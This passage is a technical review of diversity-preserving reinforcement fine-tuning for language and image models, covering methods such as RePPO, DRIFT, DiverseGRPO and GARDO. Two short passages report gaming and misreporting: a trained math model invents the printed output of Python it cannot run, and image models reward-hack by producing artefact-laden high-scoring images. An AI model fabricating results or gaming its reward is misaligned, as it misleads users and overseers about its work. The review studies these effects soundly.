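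*SPARQ* (2025) applies the idea to reasoning problems. It scores a problem by the share of attempts that fail, and gives zero to problems outside a chosen range of difficulty. Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026), in *DéjàQ*, note that SPARQ generates its problems once, before training. Their method updates a MAP-Elites archive of mathematics problems while a 7-billion-parameter model trains on it with GRPO. The quality of a problem is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the current model solves it. Quality is highest when p is 50% and zero when the model always or never solves the problem, in which case the problem gives GRPO no signal.

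The model itself writes new problems by changing the setting of old ones, adding irrelevant details or altering the mathematics. Röpke and colleagues found that this worked better than either ordinary training or choosing existing problems of suitable difficulty.

DéjàQ's cells, however, record only the setting of a problem. In one example, a problem about fog covering a city becomes one about a fog experiment in a field. It moves from the "environmental" cell to the "scientific" one, but the calculation and the answer, 2048, stay the same. A full archive can therefore contain many problems solved by the same reasoning, so mathematical diversity depends on the mutations that change a problem's structure.

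### Learning quality and behaviour from feedback

Creative writing has no program that checks the quality of texts or sorts them into cells. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023) uses a language model's ratings as the quality score in an archive of creative texts. In a study, human raters tended to give higher ratings to texts that the model had scored higher.

*Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) learns the behaviour descriptor instead, by fitting it to human feedback. In tests with MAP-Elites on a standard set of quality-diversity problems, the learned descriptor matched what people wanted much better than descriptors derived from the data alone, and the final solutions were more diverse by human standards. A similar descriptor could in principle supply the modes for replay on open-ended prompts, but replay would then also preserve any false distinctions the descriptor makes.

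## Training several diverse models at once

Mode replay and EliteReplay train one policy to retain every mode. A developer can instead train a small population of policies to behave differently from one another, so that each needs to retain only one or two modes. This is closer to classical niching, because each policy has its own parameters, so updating one doesn't change the others.

A population of specialists also wastes fewer samples. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano, 2026) considers a problem with five modes. Even a policy that samples all five with equal probability has a 3.84% chance of covering them in five samples, and it finds 3.4 on average (the average is this report's calculation). Five policies that each specialise in a different mode cover all five every time, with one sample each.

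### The Soft QD objective

*Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) replaces the cells of an archive with a smooth measure of coverage. Each solution acts as a light source in behaviour space, with brightness equal to its quality. The light fades with distance along a bell-shaped curve, and at each point only the strongest light counts. The Soft QD Score is the total of that light over the whole space, so a set of solutions scores well if its members are both good and spread out.

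The total is hard to maximise directly, so they use a lower bound. Leaving out a constant factor, it is

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−dᵢⱼ² / ℓ²),

where fᵢ is the quality of solution i, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the behaviours of i and j, and the second sum covers every pair. The first sum counts some light twice where two sources overlap, and the second subtracts the overlap. Because the penalty depends on both qualities, weak solutions can improve before they have to separate.

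The interaction scale ℓ acts as a niche radius without a sharp cutoff. A pair at distance ℓ incurs 37% of the full penalty, and a pair at 2ℓ about 2%.

Under the bound, two identical solutions of quality 1 score 2 − 1 = 1, the same as one alone, so a second copy adds nothing, as under clearing with a capacity of 1. Three identical solutions score 3 − 3 = 0, although their true Soft QD Score is the same as that of one. This happens because the bound subtracts overlaps pair by pair, which removes too much when several solutions overlap. Raising a solution's quality never lowers the true score, so the negative task weights that made RePPO's exact gradient unstable come from the bound (derived here).

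Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared SQUAD, an algorithm that follows the gradient of this bound, with archive methods on a test problem. With four behaviour features, two methods with archives of 10,000 cells were slightly ahead. With 16 features, the cells were too sparse to guide the search well, and SQUAD had the best average on both overall measures, though its lead over the best archive method was statistically significant on only one.

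### A reward for each member

SQUAD needs to calculate how each parameter changes a solution's behaviour, which it can't do through sampled text. RePPO, from Hedayatian and colleagues, avoids this calculation by defining a policy's behaviour descriptor as the expected total of signals observed while the policy acts, such as whether a robot's foot is touching the ground. Reinforcement learning can raise or lower this total by treating the signals as rewards.

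The gradient of the Soft QD bound for member k is therefore an ordinary policy gradient with the reward

w × (task reward) + c · (behaviour signals).

The vector c adds up a push away from every other member i:

c = Σ (2√(fₖfᵢ) / ℓ²) exp(−dₖᵢ² / ℓ²) (bₖ − bᵢ),

where b is a member's descriptor. RePPO fixes the task weight w at 1.

Suppose two members of quality 1 differ only in how often they check their work, with descriptors of 0.3 and 0.1, and ℓ² is 0.5. The formula gives the first member a weight of +0.74 on checking and the second a weight of −0.74, so the first earns extra reward for checking more and the second for checking less. The weights are largest in size when the members are about 0.7ℓ apart, and fall to 9% of that maximum at 2ℓ (calculated here). RePPO never copies or removes members, so a crowded member changes its behaviour instead of leaving fewer offspring.

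RePPO standardises the task advantage and each behaviour advantage separately before combining them, and it caps the length of the weight vector. GRPO can cancel the weight of a diversity bonus when every answer in a group is correct, but in RePPO the weight still has its intended effect.

Performance changed gradually as the interaction scale varied over a 250-fold range of ℓ², whereas fitness sharing can lose peaks after small changes to its radius. In a population of 32 simulated humanoids, raising ℓ² from 0.02 to 0.1 increased the effective number of behaviours from 4.8 to 6.3 and lowered the mean score from 6,703 to 6,200. At 0.5, the effective number was 6.8 and the mean score was 5,348. Beyond that, diversity fell slightly because the members moved to the corners of behaviour space and left the centre empty.

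### The Vendi Score

The effective number of behaviours is a Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng defined in *The Vendi Score* (2022). To compute it for n items, one builds an n × n table of the similarities between them and divides it by n. The eigenvalues λ of this matrix are never negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as shares in an entropy formula:

Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when all are completely dissimilar. If the items form separate groups of identical members, each eigenvalue is one group's share of the items. Five models split 3 and 2 between two styles have eigenvalues of 0.6 and 0.4 and a score of 1.96. The score also accounts for partial similarity, so two models with a similarity of 0.5 score 1.75 (both example scores are calculated here).

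The Vendi Score depends on how similarity falls with distance, so it has its own niche radius. Hedayatian and colleagues define similarity as exp(−d²), which falls to one half at a distance of 0.83.

### Five adapters on mathematics problems

Hedayatian and colleagues trained populations of five models, using Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B as base models. Each member was a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to a frozen base model that the whole population shared. Training lasted 100 rounds and used 5,584 problems from the MATH dataset. In each round, all members received the same 128 problems and wrote eight solutions to each.

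Four descriptors measured the style of a solution: the share of Python code, the rate of explicit self-checking, the share of mathematical notation and the use of lists and headings. An incorrect solution scored zero on all four, so a member could not establish a style through wrong answers. The diversity weights could not exceed 0.5, compared with a weight of 1 for correctness.

One comparison method trained five adapters the same way but without repulsion. Another gave the base model five different style instructions, and the table shows the more accurate of two such sets. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts which member wrote a solution from its words alone. Random guessing would be correct 20% of the time.

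| Base model | Method | Pass@1 | Vendi Score | Author identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Style instructions | 0.275 | 1.08 | 44% |
| | Independent training | 0.423 | 1.04 | 41% |
| | RePPO | 0.413 | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite-4.1-3B | Style instructions | 0.194 | 1.03 | 37% |
| | Independent training | 0.560 | 1.03 | 53% |
| | RePPO | 0.550 | 2.57 | 81% |

RePPO produced clearly different members but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. The drop came mainly from one member in each population, which was the member that wrote code on Qwen3 and one that usually skipped the separate reasoning block before its solution on Granite.

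The Vendi Scores of the two base models aren't directly comparable. Wrong answers count as zero, so a member's average descriptor can't exceed its accuracy. At 41% accuracy, two members at opposite extremes of one style have a similarity of at least 0.51, while at 55% the minimum is 0.30 (derived here). Granite's higher accuracy therefore leaves more room for a high score.

The added diversity did not help the populations solve more problems. With eight samples from each member, the RePPO population solved 71.5% of the problems on Qwen3 and the independently trained one 71.3%. On Granite, the figures were 79.1% and 79.3%.

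The members differed mostly in presentation. In one published example, about seating two boys next to each other in a row, every member treated the boys as a single block and did the same calculation. Methods varied somewhat on a question about the area of a triangle, where four of the Qwen3 members used Heron's formula and the fifth worked out the height.

Some members also satisfied the descriptors in unhelpful ways. The code-writing member included Python in 92% of its solutions, almost always after solving the problem in prose. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which matched what the program would have printed only half the time. Some of Granite's self-checking just repeated the same check.

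### When diversity found a better strategy

RePPO did find a better strategy in Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player controls a submarine. Hedayatian and colleagues trained eight policies on the game's raw images and described each by the submarine's average horizontal position and depth. All the independently trained policies kept the submarine near the sea floor, but repulsion pushed some members of the RePPO population into shallower water. In four of five runs, the best member stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained policy. The best score averaged 3,382 with RePPO and 1,907 without repulsion.

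Repulsion helped on this deceptive problem because one of the descriptors, depth, happened to separate the better strategy from the common one. The style descriptors used for mathematics had no such connection to solving more problems. Seaquest was also the exception: in the other three games tested, the best scores were within about 5% of those from independent training.

### What a population costs

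The training RePPO needs grows with the number of members, while the training an archive needs grows with the number of cells it has to fill. On the humanoid task, the 32 RePPO policies had a mean score of 6,130 and a Vendi Score of 6.4. The archive method PPGA kept 598 competent policies with a similar mean score (6,298), but their Vendi Score was 3.0, and training used a third more simulation steps. On a four-legged robot, the archive method DCRL-ME was more diverse than RePPO (2.7 compared with 1.8), but its policies scored less than half as much. Hedayatian and colleagues still recommend archives for covering a behaviour space exhaustively.

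With adapters, a population of language models takes little space to store. Each Qwen3 adapter has 34.9 million parameters, about 2% as many as the base model. *PopuLoRA* (2026), which trains adapters as teachers and students, notes that a server can keep one base model of tens of gigabytes in memory and add adapters of tens of megabytes each. The server can also process requests for different adapters in the same batch.

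Five RePPO members need roughly five times as much training as one, because each member writes its own solutions and has its own critic, a second adapter that estimates future rewards. Hedayatian and colleagues didn't compare the population with a single language model given five times the training.

### Competing for problems

Mahajan and colleagues compared a population with a single policy, using similar amounts of training compute. They trained five adapters together to maximise pass@5, with one answer from each adapter and no diversity reward. If m of the five answers were correct, they gave one of the correct answers, chosen at random, an advantage of 1 − m/5 and gave the other four answers zero.

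A correct answer therefore has an expected advantage of 0.80 if no other member solved the problem, 0.30 if one other did and 0.05 if three others did (calculated here). This advantage falls faster than the reward under fitness sharing, which would be 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Members get the largest advantage on problems that the others fail, so they specialise without any measure of similarity between texts.

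On Sudoku puzzles, the population raised pass@5 from 74.2% to 80.3%. A single adapter with five times the rank, which gave it as many parameters as the whole population, stayed at 74.2%. Five independently trained adapters also did worse than the jointly trained ones. In the population, 44% of the puzzles were solved by exactly one adapter, and only 6% were solved by all five. The population also had a higher pass@5 than the single policy on the other three tasks, which covered arithmetic, logic puzzles and word problems.

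These gains depend on using every adapter once. When Mahajan and colleagues chose one of the five adapters at random for each answer, pass@5 was below the single policy's on three of the four tasks. The single policy also had a higher pass@1 on most tasks. The objective does not reward a second way of solving a problem, so the population covers more problems but does not necessarily find more ways of solving each one.

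Evolutionary computation researchers call this kind of competition implicit fitness sharing. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, use it to evolve models by merging their weights. Each test question has a limited amount of credit, which the models share in proportion to their scores on it. If 20 models solve a one-point question, each gets 1/20 of a point, but if only one model solves it, that model gets the full point. The method also pairs each model with a partner that does well on questions where the first does badly.

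Abrantes and colleagues argue that useful descriptors become harder to design by hand as models and tasks grow more complex. In their test on handwritten digits, MAP-Elites sorted small networks by their accuracy on odd digits and on even digits, so it reserved places for networks that were bad at both. When the search started from random networks, implicit sharing reached much higher accuracy than MAP-Elites.

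### Populations made by merging

CycleQD also uses task scores as descriptors. In *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD*, Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues (2024) began with three versions of Llama-3-8B, one fine-tuned for coding, one for operating-system commands and one for database queries. They built three MAP-Elites archives. Each uses the score on one task as quality and sorts models into a 15 × 15 grid by their scores on the other two. CycleQD cycles through the archives, producing each new model by merging two elites and randomly rescaling parts of the result. Every new model can then enter any of the three archives.

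After 1,200 generations, Kuroki and colleagues merged the best model from each archive into one. It averaged 52.4% on the three tasks, compared with 47.0% for a model fine-tuned on all the data at once and 51.6% for NSGA-II, an evolutionary method that optimises several goals together. CycleQD can return hundreds of models, but these results come from the merged model alone. They show that diversity can help build one good model, but they don't measure how useful the population is by itself.

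*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the population itself. Its system, AC/DC, evolves merged models alongside a growing set of tasks written by a larger model. It records which tasks each model solves and scores each model by its average distance from the nearest models that outperform it. A weaker model can therefore survive if it solves different tasks from the stronger ones. The method doesn't need cells or a radius.

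Dai and colleagues measured coverage, the share of benchmark questions that at least one model answers correctly. Across four families of base models, three evolved models covered 4.0% more than three hand-picked experts and 2.5% more than three samples from one general model. Nearly all of the gain over the general model came from the DeepSeek family, where it was 9.4%. In the other three families, the evolved models and the general model differed by at most 0.5%.

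## Diversity rewards for image models

Reinforcement fine-tuning makes the outputs of image generators less diverse, much as it does for language models. No program can check whether an image is correct, so the reward usually comes from a model trained to predict which of two images people prefer, which gives every image a graded score. Images vary continuously, so the boundaries between modes depend on how similarity is measured. If the niching results carry over, diversity rewards for images should be very sensitive to the choice of similarity measure and should sometimes reward flawed images because they are rare.

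### Denoising steps as actions

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, following the prompt. A flow model learns a velocity that carries noise towards an image, and each starting noise normally leads to one fixed result. Reinforcement learning needs choices with probabilities, so Flow-GRPO, a widely used version of GRPO for flow models, adds fresh noise at every step.

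Each denoising step counts as an action. The model takes the current noisy image, the prompt and the step number, and predicts the centre of a bell-shaped distribution from which the sampler draws the next, slightly cleaner image. Only the finished image receives a reward. GRPO compares the rewards of a group of finished images for one prompt and applies each image's advantage to all of its steps.

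Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *DiverseGRPO*, measured when images become different by letting them share their first generation steps and then diverge. The first third of the steps accounted for about 66% of the variety. Early steps determine an image's overall structure, and later ones mostly refine it.

Entropy, a common measure of a language model's diversity, can miss a loss of diversity in flow models. *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails* (2026) describes diversity collapsing while the policy's entropy stays constant. This is probably because a preset schedule determines how much noise each step adds, so the entropy of each step can't fall even if all the predicted centres lead to the same picture (derived here).

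### Why one score produces one look

Liu, Huang and colleagues treat the different looks a model can produce for a prompt as modes. In their model of training, the log of the ratio between two looks' probabilities changes at a rate equal to the gap between their average scores, so the higher-scoring look eventually takes over, however small the gap. Right-or-wrong rewards often give several modes exactly the same average score, but graded scores almost never do.

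A weak KL penalty does little to prevent this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Dirac Delta* that as the penalty weakens, the optimal policy shrinks to a Dirac delta, a distribution with all its probability on the single highest-scoring image. Their KL baseline uses β = 0.001. At that setting, if two images were equally likely before training and one scores just 0.01 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, the optimal policy gives that image nearly all of their combined probability (calculated here).

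The look that training favours also reflects the reward model's biases. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that the reward model HPS-v2.1 gives high scores to smooth, glossy images even when the prompt asks for something else. They built a benchmark of 3,200 prompts that request particular faces, styles, layouts and tones. Training the image model FLUX with Flow-GRPO raised its HPS-v2.1 score from 0.310 to 0.367 but lowered its coverage of artistic styles from 0.179 to 0.044 and its tonal variety from 0.408 to 0.168.

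Their remedy changes the score instead of adding a diversity bonus. They freeze the image model while learning a correction to the prompt's representation inside the reward model, then train the image model on the corrected score. Style coverage rose to 0.253 and tonal variety to 0.412, with an HPS-v2.1 score of 0.343. A group-level bonus addresses a different problem, because it compares images made from the same prompt. It does not directly reward differences between images from a watercolour prompt and images from a photograph prompt (derived here).

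### DRIFT

Liu, Li and colleagues propose a method called DRIFT, which changes three parts of training.

1. **Selection.** The model generates twice as many images as it needs, such as 16 for a group of eight. DRIFT measures the distances between them with DreamSim, an embedding model tuned to human judgements of visual similarity. It finds the image with the closest set of seven neighbours and trains on those eight.
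2. **Prompt noise.** DRIFT adds random noise to the prompt's embedding. The noise is strongest at the first steps and disappears after 60% of the denoising.
3. **Diversity reward.** Each image earns its average squared DreamSim distance from the others in its group, up to a limit of 1. DRIFT standardises this reward separately from the quality score and adds the resulting advantage with a weight of 0.5 or 0.6.

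The first part, which the paper calls "reward-concentrated sampling", selects images by visual similarity, not reward. This seems an odd way to protect diversity, since it discards the most unusual images. If 12 of 16 images share one look and four share another, all eight selected images come from the common look. GRPO then compares these images only with each other, which leaves the balance between the two looks unchanged, as in crowding (derived here).

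In a separate test, training on the selected eight images gave a DreamSim diversity of 0.582 and a reward of 0.730, compared with 0.468 and 0.536 when training used all 16. Generating 16 images and selecting eight made training about 28% slower than generating only eight. Prompt noise helped when Liu, Li and colleagues added it during training, but had no noticeable effect when they added it only at test time.

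The DRIFT paper describes its diversity reward as potential-based reward shaping, a way of adding rewards that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. This guarantee requires the added rewards to cancel over a complete run. In DRIFT, they add up to the diversity of the finished image, which varies between images, so the bonus can change which policy is best (derived here). In the paper's experiments, too large a weight on diversity slowed the improvement in quality.

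The main comparison used two open models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium, and the preference model PickScore as the reward. Each trained model generated 40 images for each of 40 prompts. Recall is the share of the untrained model's images that lie close to an image from the trained model. The baseline Nabla-GFlowNet is designed to sample images in proportion to the original distribution weighted by reward.

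| Method | SD 1.5, reward | SD 1.5, DreamSim | SD 1.5, recall | SD 3.5, reward | SD 3.5, DreamSim | SD 3.5, recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 0.265 | 0.748 | 1.000 | 0.173 | 0.647 | 1.000 |
| GRPO | 0.593 | 0.380 | 0.199 | 0.735 | 0.376 | 0.069 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.550 | 0.415 | 0.295 | 0.741 | 0.401 | 0.083 |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.557 | 0.419 | 0.296 | 0.711 | 0.397 | 0.090 |
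| GARDO | 0.618 | 0.457 | 0.267 | 0.854 | 0.444 | 0.139 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.653 | 0.450 | 0.274 | 0.859 | 0.440 | 0.127 |
| DRIFT | 0.919 | 0.570 | 0.297 | 0.913 | 0.469 | 0.172 |

DRIFT had the highest reward and DreamSim diversity of the trained models, but it lost most of the untrained model's range, with a recall of 30% on the older model and 17% on the newer one.

The DRIFT row appears to test the diversity reward alone. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, its gains over GRPO match, to two decimal places, the gains that the paper's component study lists for the diversity reward without selection or prompt noise. For all three parts together, that study reports 84% more DreamSim diversity and 127% more reward. The reward increase can't be relative to the GRPO score in the table, because the result would exceed the maximum of 1, so the size of the combined gain is unclear.

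### Clusters, nearest neighbours and other bonuses

DiverseGRPO sorts a group into clusters by DreamSim distance and adds a bonus that depends on cluster size. If an image's cluster holds n of the N images for a prompt, its reward is

quality + β√(N/n), with β = 0.7.

Fitness sharing would divide the quality by n. With eight images split 7 to 1, the lone image's bonus is 1.23 higher than the others'. The paper reports PickScore values of about 0.88, and if training uses the same scale, this gap outweighs any plausible difference in quality (calculated here).

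DiverseGRPO also constrains the first four denoising steps more strongly. The usual KL penalty divides by the variance of the noise, which is largest at the start, so the penalty is weakest when the composition takes shape. DiverseGRPO skips this division for the first four steps and applies no penalty to the rest.

The full method raised DreamSim diversity by 14–19% over Flow-GRPO without a KL penalty in three combinations of model and reward, with slightly higher quality scores. In one run, a rare side view of an elephant appeared at step 720, and the model kept producing such views, with improving quality. A niching method should preserve and improve rare modes in this way, though this is only one example.

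GARDO measures how unusual an image is by its cosine distance to its nearest neighbour in the group, computed with the vision model DINOv3. It multiplies the image's advantage by this distance only if the advantage is positive, so a below-average image gains nothing from being unusual. *GARDO* tests this on GenEval, a reward that checks whether the requested objects appear with the right number, colour and position. Adding the diversity term to the rest of the method raised diversity from 19.98 to 24.95 without lowering the GenEval score. The untrained model's diversity was 21.84.

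Matching a target distribution doesn't require a similarity measure. *Unified Trajectory Matching Policy Optimization* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains the policy to match reward-based target shares within each group, as DMPO does. On FLUX with PickScore as the reward, the method scored 24.30 and Flow-GRPO scored 24.23. Its diversity, measured with DINOv2 embeddings, was 0.258, compared with 0.212 for Flow-GRPO and 0.214 for the untrained model. However, each copy of an image gets its own target share, so a look that fills most of a group keeps most of the target (derived here).

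Other methods score the group as a set. *Diverse Video Generation with Determinantal Point Process-Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) represents each video as a vector and measures the volume that the group's vectors span. Two identical videos reduce this volume to zero, even if all the others differ. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) starts from a list of modes that the developer wants to cover. It adds up the group's highest score for each mode, so a second-best image for a mode adds nothing, as under clearing with a capacity of 1. *S²-RL* (2026), which generates training images for other models, keeps a running count of visits to each mode and gives larger bonuses to rarely visited ones.

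### Novelty search over prompts

A user can also get varied images without retraining the generator. Shekhawat and colleagues applied their version of fitness sharing to a language model that rewrites prompts, and both the prompts and the resulting images became more diverse.

*Evolve to Inspire* (Inch, Chaiyapattanaporn and colleagues, 2025) introduces WANDER, a novelty search that produces diverse images without training any model. It starts with a pool of images made from copies of one prompt. A language model rewrites a prompt or combines two, following an instruction such as "adjust the lighting", and FLUX generates an image from the result. The novelty of an image is its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the pool, measured with the image model CLIP. A new image replaces the least novel image in the pool if it is more novel.

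The table compares WANDER with a version that lacks the instructions and with two other evolutionary methods. LPIPS measures visual difference without using CLIP.

| Method | Vendi Score | LPIPS | Relevance to the original prompt | Tokens used |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QDAIF | 1.80 | 0.51 | 0.297 | 43,464 |
| Lluminate | 3.29 | 0.75 | 0.210 | 175,902 |
| WANDER, no instructions | 2.61 | 0.79 | 0.279 | 23,884 |
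| WANDER | 3.60 | 0.80 | 0.272 | 24,347 |

QDAIF keeps a MAP-Elites archive, and Lluminate is another novelty search. At first, Inch and colleagues tried MAP-Elites for images, but the models they used as judges couldn't consistently assign images to cells.

Searching over prompts can't cause forgetting in the generator, and it works with models whose weights are private. But each new request needs its own search, whereas a fine-tuned model can produce varied images directly. The search can find only images that the generator will produce for some prompt, so it should work poorly on a model like the one Chen, Hu and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO, which produced similar images even when prompts specified different styles (derived here).

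### How much depends on the embedding

The choice of measure can change which method looks most diverse. When Liu, Li and colleagues used another preference model, HPSv2, as the reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5, DRIFT scored higher than DiverseGRPO on DreamSim diversity (0.574 versus 0.489) but lower on the Vendi Score (45.9 versus 48.7), which estimates the number of distinct images. These Vendi Scores exceed 40, the number of images per prompt, so they must combine images from several prompts and partly reflect differences between the prompts.

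DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, so a large gain on that measure is unsurprising. With PickScore on the same model, its recall was practically the same as Nabla-GFlowNet's. Similarly, WANDER's instructions raised the Vendi Score by 38% but LPIPS by only 1%.

Ma and colleagues found that GARDO made FLUX's images more diverse than Flow-GRPO did when the reward was GenEval, but not when it was PickScore.

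DRIFT's formula may contribute to these disagreements, because an average squared distance rewards extremes more than an even spread. Four images spaced evenly along a line from 0 to 1 have an average squared distance of 0.37, and placing two at each end raises it to 0.67. A model could therefore earn a high diversity reward by producing two very different looks and nothing in between (derived here). The published results don't show whether this happened.

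These results show that the measured benefit depends on the embedding. Determining how much the embedding used in training changes what a model learns would require training the same method with several embeddings and testing all the models on the same independent measures.

The predicted effect of the niche radius also remains unconfirmed. DiverseGRPO has a kind of radius, a width parameter that determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. Its main ablations vary the weight of the bonus and the number of constrained steps, but not this width. DRIFT has no radius, only the upper limit on its diversity reward. When the limit was too low, many images reached it early in training, and diversity then fell quickly.

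### Rare artefacts

In image fine-tuning, artefacts often become common, and a bonus for rare outputs then discourages them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models exploited a wide range of rewards by producing high-scoring but unrealistic images full of artefacts. In GARDO's GenEval experiment, ordinary GRPO lowered diversity from 21.84 to 15.6 and the score from HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, from 9.70 to 6.73.

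This may explain why GARDO's diversity term also improved quality. Adding it raised the HPSv3 score from 8.61 to 9.27 on GenEval and from 9.22 to 9.75 when the reward was the accuracy of text in images.

A rare artefact is more dangerous, since it can earn a bonus just for looking different. Liu, Li and colleagues warn that noisy images can appear exceptionally diverse, so they limit the diversity reward. DRIFT's selection step should help too, because it usually discards an isolated image before training. DiverseGRPO adds its bonus to the quality score, which does not guard against rare artefacts.

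GARDO's rule protects against artefacts that score below average but not against those that the reward model wrongly scores highly. To catch these, GARDO also compares an image's rank under the training reward with its rank under two other reward models, and applies a KL penalty only to the roughly 10% of images with the most suspicious scores. *DivRL* (2026), a method for generating new images of a given subject, lets the model explore freely at first and later filters out images that no longer resemble the subject.

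The 2026 paper *Traversing the Satisfaction-Diversity Frontier in Text-to-Image Diffusion* notes that added diversity bonuses have the same weakness when an objective scores a whole set of images.

The closest observation of this problem comes from WANDER, a search with no quality score. In early experiments, Stable Diffusion 1.0 often produced low-quality images as the search progressed. Inch and colleagues didn't see this with FLUX, but they didn't measure image quality. About one image in 100 drifted from the subject of the original prompt.

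The claim that rarity bonuses increase artefacts in fine-tuning remains a prediction. The main results for DRIFT, DiverseGRPO and GARDO use average scores, which could hide a small number of badly flawed images. To test the prediction, people would have to count artefacts in images from models trained with and without the bonus.
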